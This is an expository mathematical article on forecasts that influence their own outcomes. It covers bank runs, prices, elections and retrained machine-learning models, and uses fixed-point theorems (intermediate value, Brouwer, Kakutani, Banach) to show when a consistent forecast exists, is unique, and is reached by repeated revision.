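# Existence and uniqueness of fixed points for predictions that influence their own outcomes

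## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to take out their money at once. Depositors use the figure to decide whether to withdraw, and enough withdrawals will break a bank that would otherwise have stayed open. The probability of a run after publication therefore depends on the published probability. The editor wants to print a number that is still right once readers have acted on it. Such a number is a fixed point of the function that maps the published probability to the resulting one, meaning a value that the function leaves unchanged. Whether one exists depends on how readers respond.

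Many forecasts about people influence the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that influence market prices and election forecasts that influence turnout. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) adds the example of traffic reports. When a service predicts little traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic grows. By contrast, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit, as Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

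### The response function

Let p be the published probability of a bank run, and let the response function R(p) give the probability of a run once readers have seen p. A forecast p is consistent if R(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of R. A consistent forecast is still correct after publication. If the newspaper prints a consistent forecast of 0.1, for example, the chance of a run after depositors react is 0.1. The same condition applies to forecasts of a price or a vote share, where R(p) is the price or share that follows publication.

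The bank run is an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version an AI system supplies the newspaper's forecast, and the response follows the formula

R(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those three forecasts are consistent. Every other forecast is slightly off. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the chance of a run becomes 0.246, and if it prints 0.7, the chance becomes 0.718.

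The graph of R can be drawn in a unit square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. A forecast is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, on which the two are equal. Where the graph lies above the diagonal, a run is more likely than the newspaper announced, and where it lies below, a run is less likely. The bank-run curve starts above the diagonal at R(0) = 0.081, crosses below it at 0.1, back above at 0.6 and below again at 0.9, and ends at R(1) = 0.946.

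Most of the mathematics takes R as given, without explaining why readers react as they do. The economics paper *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) instead derives the reaction from the choices of a strategic decision-maker. The condition R(p) = p can apply in both cases, but deriving R gives reasons to expect it to have one shape rather than another.

### Private, public, self-fulfilling, self-defeating

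In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner start from this distinction. An analyst who publishes a forecast must account for R, the forecast's effect on the outcome, in addition to the usual difficulty of predicting correctly.

A public forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing it brings the outcome closer to it, and self-defeating when publishing it drives the outcome further away. Suppose the bank's chance of a run is 0.1 if no forecast is published, and an editor then prints a forecast of 0.7, which raises the chance to 0.718. The forecast would have been wrong by 0.6 had it stayed private and is now wrong by 0.018, so it is highly self-fulfilling but not quite consistent.

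The sociologist Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a narrower case, in which a false belief provokes behaviour that makes it true. His parable is also a bank run, set in 1932. Depositors at a solvent bank hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In a footnote, he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", and sets it aside.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightens Merton's definition with two requirements. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must mistake their own effect for a fact that already existed. R already covers the first requirement because it assigns an outcome to every forecast, including unpublished ones. The theorems don't require the second, since R(p) = p is the same equation even if depositors understand that their withdrawals cause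 the run. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, also works with probabilities, which suits a newspaper that prints a 0.7 probability of a run instead of "there will be a run".

Usage of "self-fulfilling" varies. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, but a consistent forecast need not influence anything. If the chance of a run is 0.3 whatever the newspaper prints, then a forecast of 0.3 is consistent even though publishing it has no effect.

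### Four questions

Discussions of forecasts that influence their outcomes often run four questions together:

1. Does a consistent forecast exist?
2. Is it unique?
3. Does repeated revision reach it?
4. Is it a good forecast to publish?

Under repeated revision, the newspaper prints a forecast, observes the outcome, and prints that outcome as its next forecast, so each new forecast is R of the previous one. On the bank-run curve, starting at 0.5 gives 0.476, 0.446, 0.410, and so on down towards 0.1, while starting at 0.7 gives 0.718, 0.738, and so on up towards 0.9. These limits are two of the curve's three consistent forecasts. Revision reaches the third, 0.6, only if the newspaper starts there.

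Repeated revision may not reach a consistent forecast even when there is only one. If readers do the reverse of what they read, so that R(p) = 1 − p, the only consistent forecast is 0.5. An editor who starts at 0.3 and prints each result as the next forecast will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 indefinitely.

Accuracy is one reason to publish a consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a reader can draw no useful conclusion from p without some limit on the gap between p and R(p), and at a fixed point the gap is zero. But accuracy gives no reason to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, since either would be accurate if published, and one of them would probably lead to the bank's failure. Perdomo shows a more serious problem for predictors that issue forecasts for many individuals. Such a predictor can pass any test of how closely its forecasts match the outcomes it brings about and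 still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

### Shapes of response

Most of the theorems depend on only a few facts about the shape of R. The slope of R at p is the change in the outcome per unit change in the forecast, so the outcome moves more than the forecast where the slope is above 1 and less where it is below 1. On the bank-run curve, the slope is 0.4 at a forecast of 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

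The Lipschitz constant turns this into a single number for the whole response. It is the smallest L for which

|R(p) − R(p′)| ≤ L |p − p′|

holds for every pair of forecasts p and p′. For a smooth curve L is the steepest slope, ignoring its sign. The bank-run curve is steepest near p = 0.53, where L = 1.245. If L is below 1, R is a contraction: any two forecasts lead to outcomes that lie closer together than the forecasts did. The response 1 − p has L equal to exactly 1 and just fails to qualify.

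A response is increasing if a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome. It may be flat in places, and it may jump upward. Oesterheld and colleagues describe their curve as monotonic, which is true for practical purposes, although it falls by about 0.0001 between p = 0 and p = 0.007 before rising.

A threshold response jumps when the forecast crosses a cutoff. The plainest version has two levels, and it will serve as the running example:

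R(p) = 0.1 for p below 0.5, and R(p) = 0.8 for p from 0.5 upward.

Suppose depositors ignore any published probability of a bank run below 0.5 and panic at 0.5 or above, so that R(p), the probability of a run after a forecast of p, is 0.1 below 0.5 and 0.8 from 0.5 upward. A downward response swaps these values, with R(p) = 0.8 below 0.5 and 0.1 from 0.5 upward. This could happen if a central bank announced emergency loans only when the published probability reached 0.5. The two responses have the same cutoff and size of jump but opposite directions. Neither has a finite Lipschitz constant, because a forecast of 0.5 and one just below it, however close, lead to probabilities 0.7 apart.

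Thresholds of this kind arise whenever someone acts on a forecast by comparing it with a cutoff. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of physicians who treat patients whose predicted risk of disease exceeds a fixed level. The companion paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), describes public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, which makes the actual chance jump at that point. Both interventions help people with poor prospects, so when they work, the actual probability drops as the prediction rises past the cutoff.

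A regime-switching response follows different rules on different ranges of the forecast, with a kink or a jump where the ranges meet. For example, depositors might react so that the chance of a bank run rises with slope 0.2 for forecasts below 0.5 and slope 1.5 for forecasts above it. If the two pieces join at 0.5, the response is continuous with a kink there, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.5, however small the slope is below 0.5.

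### Morgenstern's challenge

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted economic forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man plans around what he expects the other to do, the other anticipates this, and so on without end. Similarly, if a forecaster adjusts a figure to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted figure and makes it wrong again.

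Morgenstern made other arguments against economic forecasting in the same book. According to *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010), he held that economic data came in samples too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the processes behind prices lacked the regularity that prediction needs. Fixed-point theorems bear only on the narrower claim that people's reaction to a forecast is enough to rule out a correct public forecast, even if the forecaster knows exactly what the reaction will be.

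The regress shows that correcting a forecast after each reaction may go on forever, but it does not prove that correct public forecasts are impossible. For that, Morgenstern needed to show that R(p) differs from p for every p. If R(p) = 1 − p, for example, repeated correction can produce the back-and-forth he described, but an initial forecast of 0.5 would have been correct.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous. Perdomo notes that they did not show how to find one efficiently. Morgenstern's objection may also still hold in some cases where R is not continuous, such as when physicians or school officials act on cutoffs.

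### From one number to a model

A bank that scores loan applicants uses a model, a rule with adjustable parameters θ that turns each applicant's features into a prediction. The bank's choice of model influences what applicants report about themselves, and its decisions can influence whether they repay. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a framework for such cases, called performative prediction. Its central object is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data D(θ) that results from using that model.

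Developers commonly respond to shifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that resulted from deploying the previous one, deploy the new model, collect data again and repeat. Fitting means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining then returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining, just as a consistent forecast is a fixed point of R.

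The newspaper example is a special case. Suppose the model is a single number p, each outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the loss is squared error. The mean of the outcomes, R(p), minimizes the average loss, so retraining replaces p with R(p), just as the editor does when revising the forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that, in general, the family of models may contain no perfect predictor, so a stable model can still be inaccurate. A stable model has the lowest loss in its family on the data it has caused, but a different model might have caused data that were easier to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would cause. Neither property implies the other. A developer can check stability by refitting to current data, but optimality is harder to check because current data generally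 do not reveal what another model would have caused.

The Lipschitz constant also carries over, using the ordinary distance between parameters for models and the earth mover's distance for data distributions. The earth mover's distance is the least work (mass times distance moved) needed to reshape one distribution into the other. A constant of zero means that the choice of model does not affect the data, which is the standard assumption in machine learning.

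When no single model is stable, a developer can still draw one at random from a suitable set. This random choice is a stable mixture if no single model does better than the mixture on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for convex losses such as squared error, mixtures stable to within any chosen error exist for every distribution map, even one with jumps. The table gives the guarantees for a single published probability and, in its last row, for a random choice among several.

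| Response | Theorem | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | At least one consistent forecast |
| Contraction (Lipschitz constant below 1) | Banach's fixed-point theorem | Exactly one consistent forecast, which repeated revision approaches from any start |
| Increasing, with or without jumps | Knaster–Tarski theorem | At least one consistent forecast, including a lowest and a highest |
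| Any response, including downward jumps | Minimax theorem | A random mixture of forecasts that is stable to within any chosen error |

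## Continuous responses and the existence of a correct public forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern for price forecasts, and Simon did so for election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the shared result the GMS theorem, after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. It requires the outcome to stay within fixed bounds and to respond continuously to the forecast.

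### Prices and votes

Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for an ordinary commodity. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the market price in their model depends on the price suppliers expect, which in turn depends on the published forecast.

Suppose that wheat growers who expect a price of p dollars bring p tonnes to market, and that the price then settles at 12 − p dollars. If growers expect 4 dollars, they bring 4 tonnes and the price is 8. An analyst who does not publish the forecast can correctly predict 8. But if the analyst publishes 8 and the growers believe it, they bring 8 tonnes and the price falls to 4. The response is R(p) = 12 − p, and the only consistent forecast is 6.

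If growers are sceptical and average the published forecast with their old expectation of 4, the response becomes R(p) = 10 − p/2 and the consistent forecast rises to about 6.67. Palacio-Vera stresses that the correct forecast is different for every degree of belief. To find it, a forecaster has to know how far suppliers will trust the announcement as well as how the market works, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster can find.

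Simon considered two ways polls can move voters, the bandwagon effect and the underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe the first as a shift of votes toward leading parties and the second as a shift toward trailing ones. Suppose a candidate in a two-candidate race would win 52% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie. Because of an underdog effect, she loses two percentage points for every point by which the forecast of her share exceeds 50%, and gains two for every point by which it falls short. If the forecast were 52%, she would get 48% and lose, but a forecast of about 50.67% would come true.

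### The proof for a single number

Let R be continuous, and let both p and R(p) lie between 0 and 1. Define g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Since no outcome lies below 0 or above 1,

g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

The function g is continuous because R is. Since g starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p. Then R(p) = p, so p is consistent.

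Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil. One point on the left edge of the unit square marks R(0), and another on the right edge marks R(1). If you join the points inside the square without lifting the pencil, the line must touch the diagonal. On the bank-run curve, g goes from 0.081 at p = 0 to −0.054 at p = 1, so it must cross zero at least once.

The argument also works on part of the range of forecasts. The candidate above gets more than 50% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and she cannot get more than 100% after a forecast of 100%. There is therefore a consistent forecast above 50%, in which she wins. The same holds for every continuous response in which she wins after a forecast of a tie, however strong the underdog effect.

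The bounds matter too. If speculators always push a price one dollar above the published forecast, the response is continuous but no forecast is correct.

### Several outcomes at once

A forecast may consist of several numbers, such as the vote shares of three parties. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case. Let K be a nonempty set of points in n-dimensional space that is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded and convex (it includes the line segment between any two of its points). If R is a continuous map from K to itself, then R(p) = p for some p in K.

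Forecasts that give a probability to each item on a fixed list, exactly one of which will occur, form a closed, bounded, convex set. With three items the set is a triangle, and at each corner one item is certain. The set must include its boundary because the only consistent forecast may lie there. Suppose the chance of a bank run is always halfway between the forecast p and 1, so that R(p) = (1 + p)/2. The only consistent forecast is then p = 1, so none exists if forecasts of certainty are excluded.

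*Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof starts from a grid of points in the triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. A combinatorial theorem by Scarf gives groups of grid points whose images under R lie closer and closer together as the grid becomes finer. These groups lead to a limit point p at which the probabilities in R(p) are either all at least or all at most the corresponding probabilities in p. Since the probabilities sum to 1 in both, R(p) must equal p.

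*Fixed points and free will* applies Brouwer's theorem to someone who hears a predicted probability for each of their possible actions before acting. If the actual probabilities of those actions depend continuously on the announced ones, at least one possible announcement is correct. The post acknowledges that the argument depends entirely on this continuity assumption.

### Stable models and Kakutani's theorem

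Retraining can have more than one result, because several models may tie for the lowest loss. The response to a deployed model is then a set of models, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers this case. Let K be as before, and suppose each p in K has a nonempty, convex set of responses Φ(p) inside K. Suppose also that Φ is continuous in the sense that if forecasts p₁, p₂, … approach p, and responses to them q₁, q₂, … approach q, then q is a response to p. Then some p belongs to its own response set Φ(p).

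For example, a newspaper that minimizes average absolute error should forecast 1 if a bank run is more likely than not and 0 if it is less likely. If the chance is exactly one half, all forecasts from 0 to 1 are equally good. Suppose that R(p) = 1 − p. Retraining then changes any forecast below 0.5 to 1 and any forecast above 0.5 to 0. At 0.5, retraining can produce any forecast from 0 to 1, including 0.5 itself, so the forecast 0.5 is stable.

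The theorem also shows that performatively stable models exist under three conditions. First, the set of possible parameters is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex. Second, the loss is convex in the parameters, so a model midway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. Third, the average loss of a model φ on the data D(θ) varies continuously with both φ and θ.

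To see why, let Φ(θ) be the set of models with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

- Φ(θ) is nonempty, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum.
- Φ(θ) is convex, because any model between two minimizers of a convex loss is also a minimizer.
- Φ is continuous in Kakutani's sense. If each φₖ does at least as well as every rival on D(θₖ), the limit of the φₖ does at least as well as every rival on the limiting data.

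Some θ therefore belongs to Φ(θ), which is exactly what performative stability requires.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a formula for the stable model. A coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X is a feature equal to 1 or −1, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Retraining on squared error replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the performatively optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is about 0.33.

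If the loss is not convex, a stable forecast may not exist. Suppose the newspaper minimizes the expected square root of the absolute error, which is not convex. Its best forecast is always 0 or 1, and the two tie when the chance of a run is one half. If R(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0 makes a run certain, so the best forecast becomes 1, and a forecast of 1 reduces the chance of a run to zero, so the best forecast becomes 0. No forecast is stable, even though the response and the loss are both continuous.

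The forecast 0.5 is still consistent in this case. Stability and consistency differ because the square-root loss does not reward honest probabilities. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* proves that they coincide under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, where forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true probability.

### What continuity leaves open

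Continuity does not limit the number of consistent forecasts. The bank-run curve has three, and if R(p) = p, every forecast is consistent.

Continuity also does not ensure that repeated revisions converge, but a correct public forecast can exist even when they don't. In the wheat market with trusting growers, corrections alternate between 8 and 4 without end, yet 6 is a correct forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem depended on convergence, reasoning that a correct public forecast is possible provided that successive corrections converge and the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake.

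If R is not continuous, repeatedly revised forecasts can converge even when no correct forecast exists. Suppose that R(p) = p/2 for every p above 0, but R(0) = 1. Starting from 1, the revised forecasts 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on approach 0. But publishing a forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, and no forecast above 0 is correct either, because p/2 is less than p.

The existence proofs also do not show how to find the correct forecast. If the forecast is a single number, a forecaster who knows R can find it by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half on which g changes sign. A forecaster who does not know R must estimate it or publish trial forecasts. Slightly wrong forecasts may have lasting effects, as in Rothschild's 1964 extension of the price model, described by Palacio-Vera. In that model, perfect public forecasts let the price converge to equilibrium in shrinking oscillations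 if the market is locally stable, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reaches equilibrium.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera disagrees for people who imitate one another. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, and "trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. A correct public forecast is possible in a group of trackers who fully believe it, even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement coordinates their behaviour. The forecaster's main problem with such a group is therefore getting them to believe the forecast.

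### Responses that jump down

Responses in economic models do not always meet Brouwer's conditions. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for a general exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

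A single downward jump is enough to rule out a consistent forecast. Take the downward response to the central bank's emergency loans, now with any cutoff c:

R(p) = 0.8 for p below c, and R(p) = 0.1 for p from c upward.

Only the forecasts 0.8 and 0.1 can be consistent, because no other outcome occurs. The forecast 0.8 is consistent only if the cutoff c is above 0.8, and 0.1 only if c is at most 0.1. No forecast is consistent if c is above 0.1 and at most 0.8. When c is 0.5, for example, every forecast is wrong by more than 0.3. The function g jumps from above zero to below it, and the proof uses continuity to rule out such a jump.

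People can produce such a response on purpose. A comment on *Fixed points and free will* describes someone with two options who wants to defeat a predictor. If the predictor gives either option a chance of 75% or more, the person takes the other one. Otherwise, the person takes the first option. The probability of taking the first option is therefore 100% when its forecast is below 75% and 0% otherwise, so no forecast is correct.

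Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a machine-learning example of the same kind. The model is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The outcome is always 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining from θ = 0 alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists, although a random mixture of models can restore a form of stability. The model θ = 1/2 is still performatively optimal, with a loss of 1/4, which is lower than that of any other model.

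Smoothing out the jump restores a consistent forecast but may not help much in practice. Suppose the central bank phases in its loans, so that the chance of a run falls in a straight line from 0.8 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.51. The consistent forecast is about 0.4986. If the editor rounds it to 50%, the chance of a run is 45%, and if the editor prints 49%, the chance is 80%.

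### Aubert's objection and forecasts on a grid

Printed forecasts and vote counts take discrete values, which led the Norwegian algebraist Karl Egil Aubert to attack Simon's proof in 1982. According to MacTutor's *Karl Egil Aubert*, he considered the use of continuous variables illegitimate. He also denied that mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible, and thought the proof unnecessary because published election forecasts had already come true. He complained, too, that Simon had used Brouwer's theorem where the intermediate value theorem would do. The intermediate value theorem is enough for one candidate's vote share, but not for the shares of three or more parties.

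Simon replied, and Aubert answered him in 1983. By Aubert's account, Simon held that conclusions deduced mathematically from empirical premises are necessarily empirically valid. Aubert rejected this, especially for a premise such as continuity, which he called "empirically meaningless" in this context. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* similarly argues that the burden of Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical. In a letter defending his book *Impossibility* against a reviewer, the physicist John Barrow (1998, *In short*) also objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

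Simon's conclusion follows from his premises, so the dispute is about continuity. Aubert has a point, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite table of forecasts and outcomes, including one taken from the downward jump. Continuity therefore doesn't restrict the outcomes at the forecasts an editor can print.

But the proof does not need continuity if an approximately correct forecast will do. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N equal steps, and suppose that moving the forecast by one step never changes the outcome by more than d. Some forecast on the grid is then wrong by at most

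(d + 1/N)/2.

As before, g is at least 0 at the bottom of the range and at most 0 at the top, so the grid contains two neighbouring forecasts, p and p + 1/N, with g(p) ≥ 0 and g(p + 1/N) ≤ 0. Between them, g falls by R(p) − R(p + 1/N) + 1/N, which is at most d + 1/N. The errors of the two forecasts add up to this fall, so the smaller error is at most (d + 1/N)/2.

Suppose that in an election with 10,000 voters, changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 20 votes. Then at least one possible forecast is wrong by at most 10 votes, because the bound on the error is 10.5 and votes are whole numbers.

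An exact forecast may still be impossible. If 101 people vote and a forecast of k votes for a candidate always leads to 101 − k votes, a correct forecast would have to be 50.5, which is not a whole number. The best forecasts, 50 and 51, are each wrong by one vote, which equals the bound. But if a higher forecast never lowers the vote, some whole-number forecast is exactly right, whatever the value of d.

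Aubert's objection therefore defeats the claim that an exact forecast must exist, but an election forecast can be wrong by a few votes and still be useful. Researchers could also estimate d by comparing reactions to slightly different forecasts, which they could not do for continuity. Barrow's argument is strongest for a single person who reacts predictably, because one forecast can completely flip that person's choice, which makes d equal to 1 and the bound useless.

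In a large group, d depends on how people's cutoffs are distributed. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person switches between two actions when the share of others they expect to cooperate crosses a personal cutoff. If everyone expects what the forecast predicts, a one-step change in the forecast affects only the people whose cutoffs lie within that step, and they are a small share of the group when cutoffs vary widely. When a central bank or a school applies one cutoff to everybody, the whole response occurs within a single step, and a finer grid does not make it smaller.

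## Weak responses and Banach's contraction theorem

Continuity guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, but there may be several, and repeated revision may not converge to any of them. Neither problem arises if the public's response is weak enough. If the response function R is a contraction, meaning that it has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, then exactly one forecast is consistent, and repeated revision converges to it from any starting point. Stefan Banach proved the general theorem in his doctoral thesis of 1920, which appeared in print in 1922.

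### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for any nonempty, complete set with a measure of distance. A set is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is complete. Let R map such a set to itself with L below 1, start from any forecast p₀, and let p₁ = R(p₀), p₂ = R(p₁) and so on. The proof follows Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* and has four steps.

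1. Successive gaps shrink. The gap between pₙ and pₙ₊₁ is the gap between R(pₙ₋₁) and R(pₙ), which is at most L times the gap between pₙ₋₁ and pₙ. Repeating this n times gives |pₙ₊₁ − pₙ| ≤ Lⁿ |p₁ − p₀|.
2. The sequence converges. The distance from pₙ to any later forecast is at most the sum of the gaps between them, and so at most (Lⁿ + Lⁿ⁺¹ + …) |p₁ − p₀|. This geometric series adds up to Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the first step, which approaches zero as n grows. Since the set is complete, the forecasts have a limit p*.
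3. The limit is fixed. A contraction is continuous, so R(pₙ) approaches R(p*). But R(pₙ) is pₙ₊₁, which approaches p*. Hence R(p*) = p*.
4. There is only one fixed point. If p* and q* were two different ones, then |p* − q*| = |R(p*) − R(q*)| ≤ L |p* − q*|. Dividing by |p* − q*| gives 1 ≤ L, which is false.

Continuity does its work in the third step. Without it, revised forecasts can converge to a limit that is not consistent.

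### How close a revised forecast is

The second step also limits the error after n revisions:

|pₙ − p*| ≤ Lⁿ/(1 − L) × |p₁ − p₀|.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so that L is 0.5. An editor who starts at 0 prints 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375, 0.3875 and so on, approaching 0.4. The first step is 0.2, so the bound after n revisions is 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ. Six revisions bring the forecast within one percentage point of 0.4, and nine bring it within a tenth of a point. The actual error equals the bound here, so no smaller bound can hold for all contractions with the same L and first step.

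For most responses the bound is too cautious, and the editor can do better by looking at the latest revision:

|pₙ − p*| ≤ L/(1 − L) × |pₙ − pₙ₋₁|.

When L is 0.5, the remaining error is at most the size of the last change. When L is 0.9, the error may be up to nine times the last change, so a small revision is weaker evidence that the prediction is close to the fixed point. Conrad compares the two bounds for the cosine function, which maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself with L about 0.84 and has its fixed point near 0.739. Starting from 0, the first bound guarantees an error below 0.001 after 51 steps, and the second after 22.

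By the first bound with n = 0, even a single published forecast p is within |R(p) − p|/(1 − L) of the consistent forecast. If L is 0.5 and a forecast turns out wrong by 0.05, the consistent forecast is at most 0.1 away. Small errors in measuring outcomes also have a limited effect. If each measured outcome is off by at most η, the distance from the consistent forecast after a revision is at most L times the previous distance plus η, so in the long run it is at most η/(1 − L).

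All these bounds require a value for L, but past forecasts give only a minimum. If raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the outcome by 0.05, then L is at least 0.5, but the response could be steeper between forecasts that no one has tried.

R must also stay the same from one revision to the next. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues emphasize in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that, in the standard framework of performative prediction, the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed. Depositors who remember last month's wrong forecast may react differently. A forecaster who already knows R can avoid this problem by revising on paper and publishing only the final figure. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about developers who can simulate the public's response, since they can retrain as often as they like without deploying anything.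 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Brown and colleagues in which retraining still converges when responses depend on the past, under a broader limit on sensitivity.

### What each hypothesis does

Completeness ensures that the allowed forecasts include the limit that revised forecasts approach. For example, if the chance of a run is always halfway between the forecast and 1, L is 0.5 and revised forecasts approach 1. If the newspaper won't print a forecast of 1, no forecast it can print is a fixed point.

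The requirement that R map the set to itself matters when R is a contraction on only part of the range. The bank-run curve with consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 has L = 1.245 overall, so it is not a contraction. But between 0 and 0.25 its slope never exceeds 0.89, and forecasts in that interval lead to outcomes between about 0.08 and 0.20, which are also in the interval. Banach's theorem therefore applies there, so 0.1 is the only consistent forecast below 0.25, and repeated revision from any starting forecast in the interval converges to it.

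It is not enough for R to bring every pair of forecasts closer together. Suppose that speculators respond to a price forecast of x dollars, where x is at least 1, by pushing the price to x + 1/x. Two forecasts x and y lead to prices whose distance is

|x − y| × (1 − 1/(xy)),

which is always less than |x − y|. Yet the price always exceeds the forecast, so no forecast is consistent. Starting from 1, revisions give 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and so on without limit. The factor 1 − 1/(xy) is 0.5 for forecasts of 1 and 2 but 0.991 for forecasts of 10 and 11, and it gets as close to 1 as one likes. No single L below 1 works for every pair, so the gaps between revisions need not shrink geometrically.

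Forecasts of a probability cannot escape to infinity like this. A theorem by Edelstein, which Conrad also proves, covers all compact sets, including closed and bounded sets of numbers. If R brings every pair of different points in such a set closer together, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision converges to it from any start. A fixed point exists because some forecast p has the smallest error |R(p) − p|, and if that error were not zero, R(p) would have a smaller one.

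Edelstein's theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. For example, if R(p) = p − p²/2, then any two different forecasts between 0 and 1 lead to outcomes that are closer together than the forecasts were, and the only consistent forecast is 0. Starting from 1, the forecast is still about 0.019 after 100 revisions. With the response 0.2 + 0.5p, ten revisions reduced the error to 0.0004.

### Repeated maps that contract

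A threshold response has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Banach's theorem does not apply to it directly. But revision can still work. Take the running example, in which the chance of a run jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, and move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9:

R(p) = 0.1 for p below 0.9, and R(p) = 0.8 for p from 0.9 upward.

Depositors now panic only at forecasts of 0.9 or above. If the newspaper prints 0.95, the outcome is 0.8, but a forecast of 0.8 does not cause a panic, so the next outcome is 0.1. Applying R twice gives 0.1 whatever the first forecast was. This two-step map is therefore a contraction with Lipschitz constant 0, even though R is discontinuous at 0.9.

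This is enough for Banach's conclusion. Suppose that R applied N times, written Rᴺ, is a contraction on a complete set. Then Rᴺ has exactly one fixed point, a. Applying R to both sides of Rᴺ(a) = a gives Rᴺ(R(a)) = R(a), so R(a) is also a fixed point of Rᴺ and must equal a. R has no other fixed point, because any fixed point of R is also a fixed point of Rᴺ. Each application of Rᴺ advances the revisions by N steps, so the revisions form N interleaved sequences that all converge to a.

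Whether applying R repeatedly produces a contraction depends on the position of the cutoff. If the cutoff is at 0.5, the outcomes 0.1 and 0.8 lie on opposite sides of it, and both are consistent. Applying R twice then gives the same result as applying it once, so no number of repetitions produces a contraction. If R instead jumps downward at 0.5, forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.1 forever.

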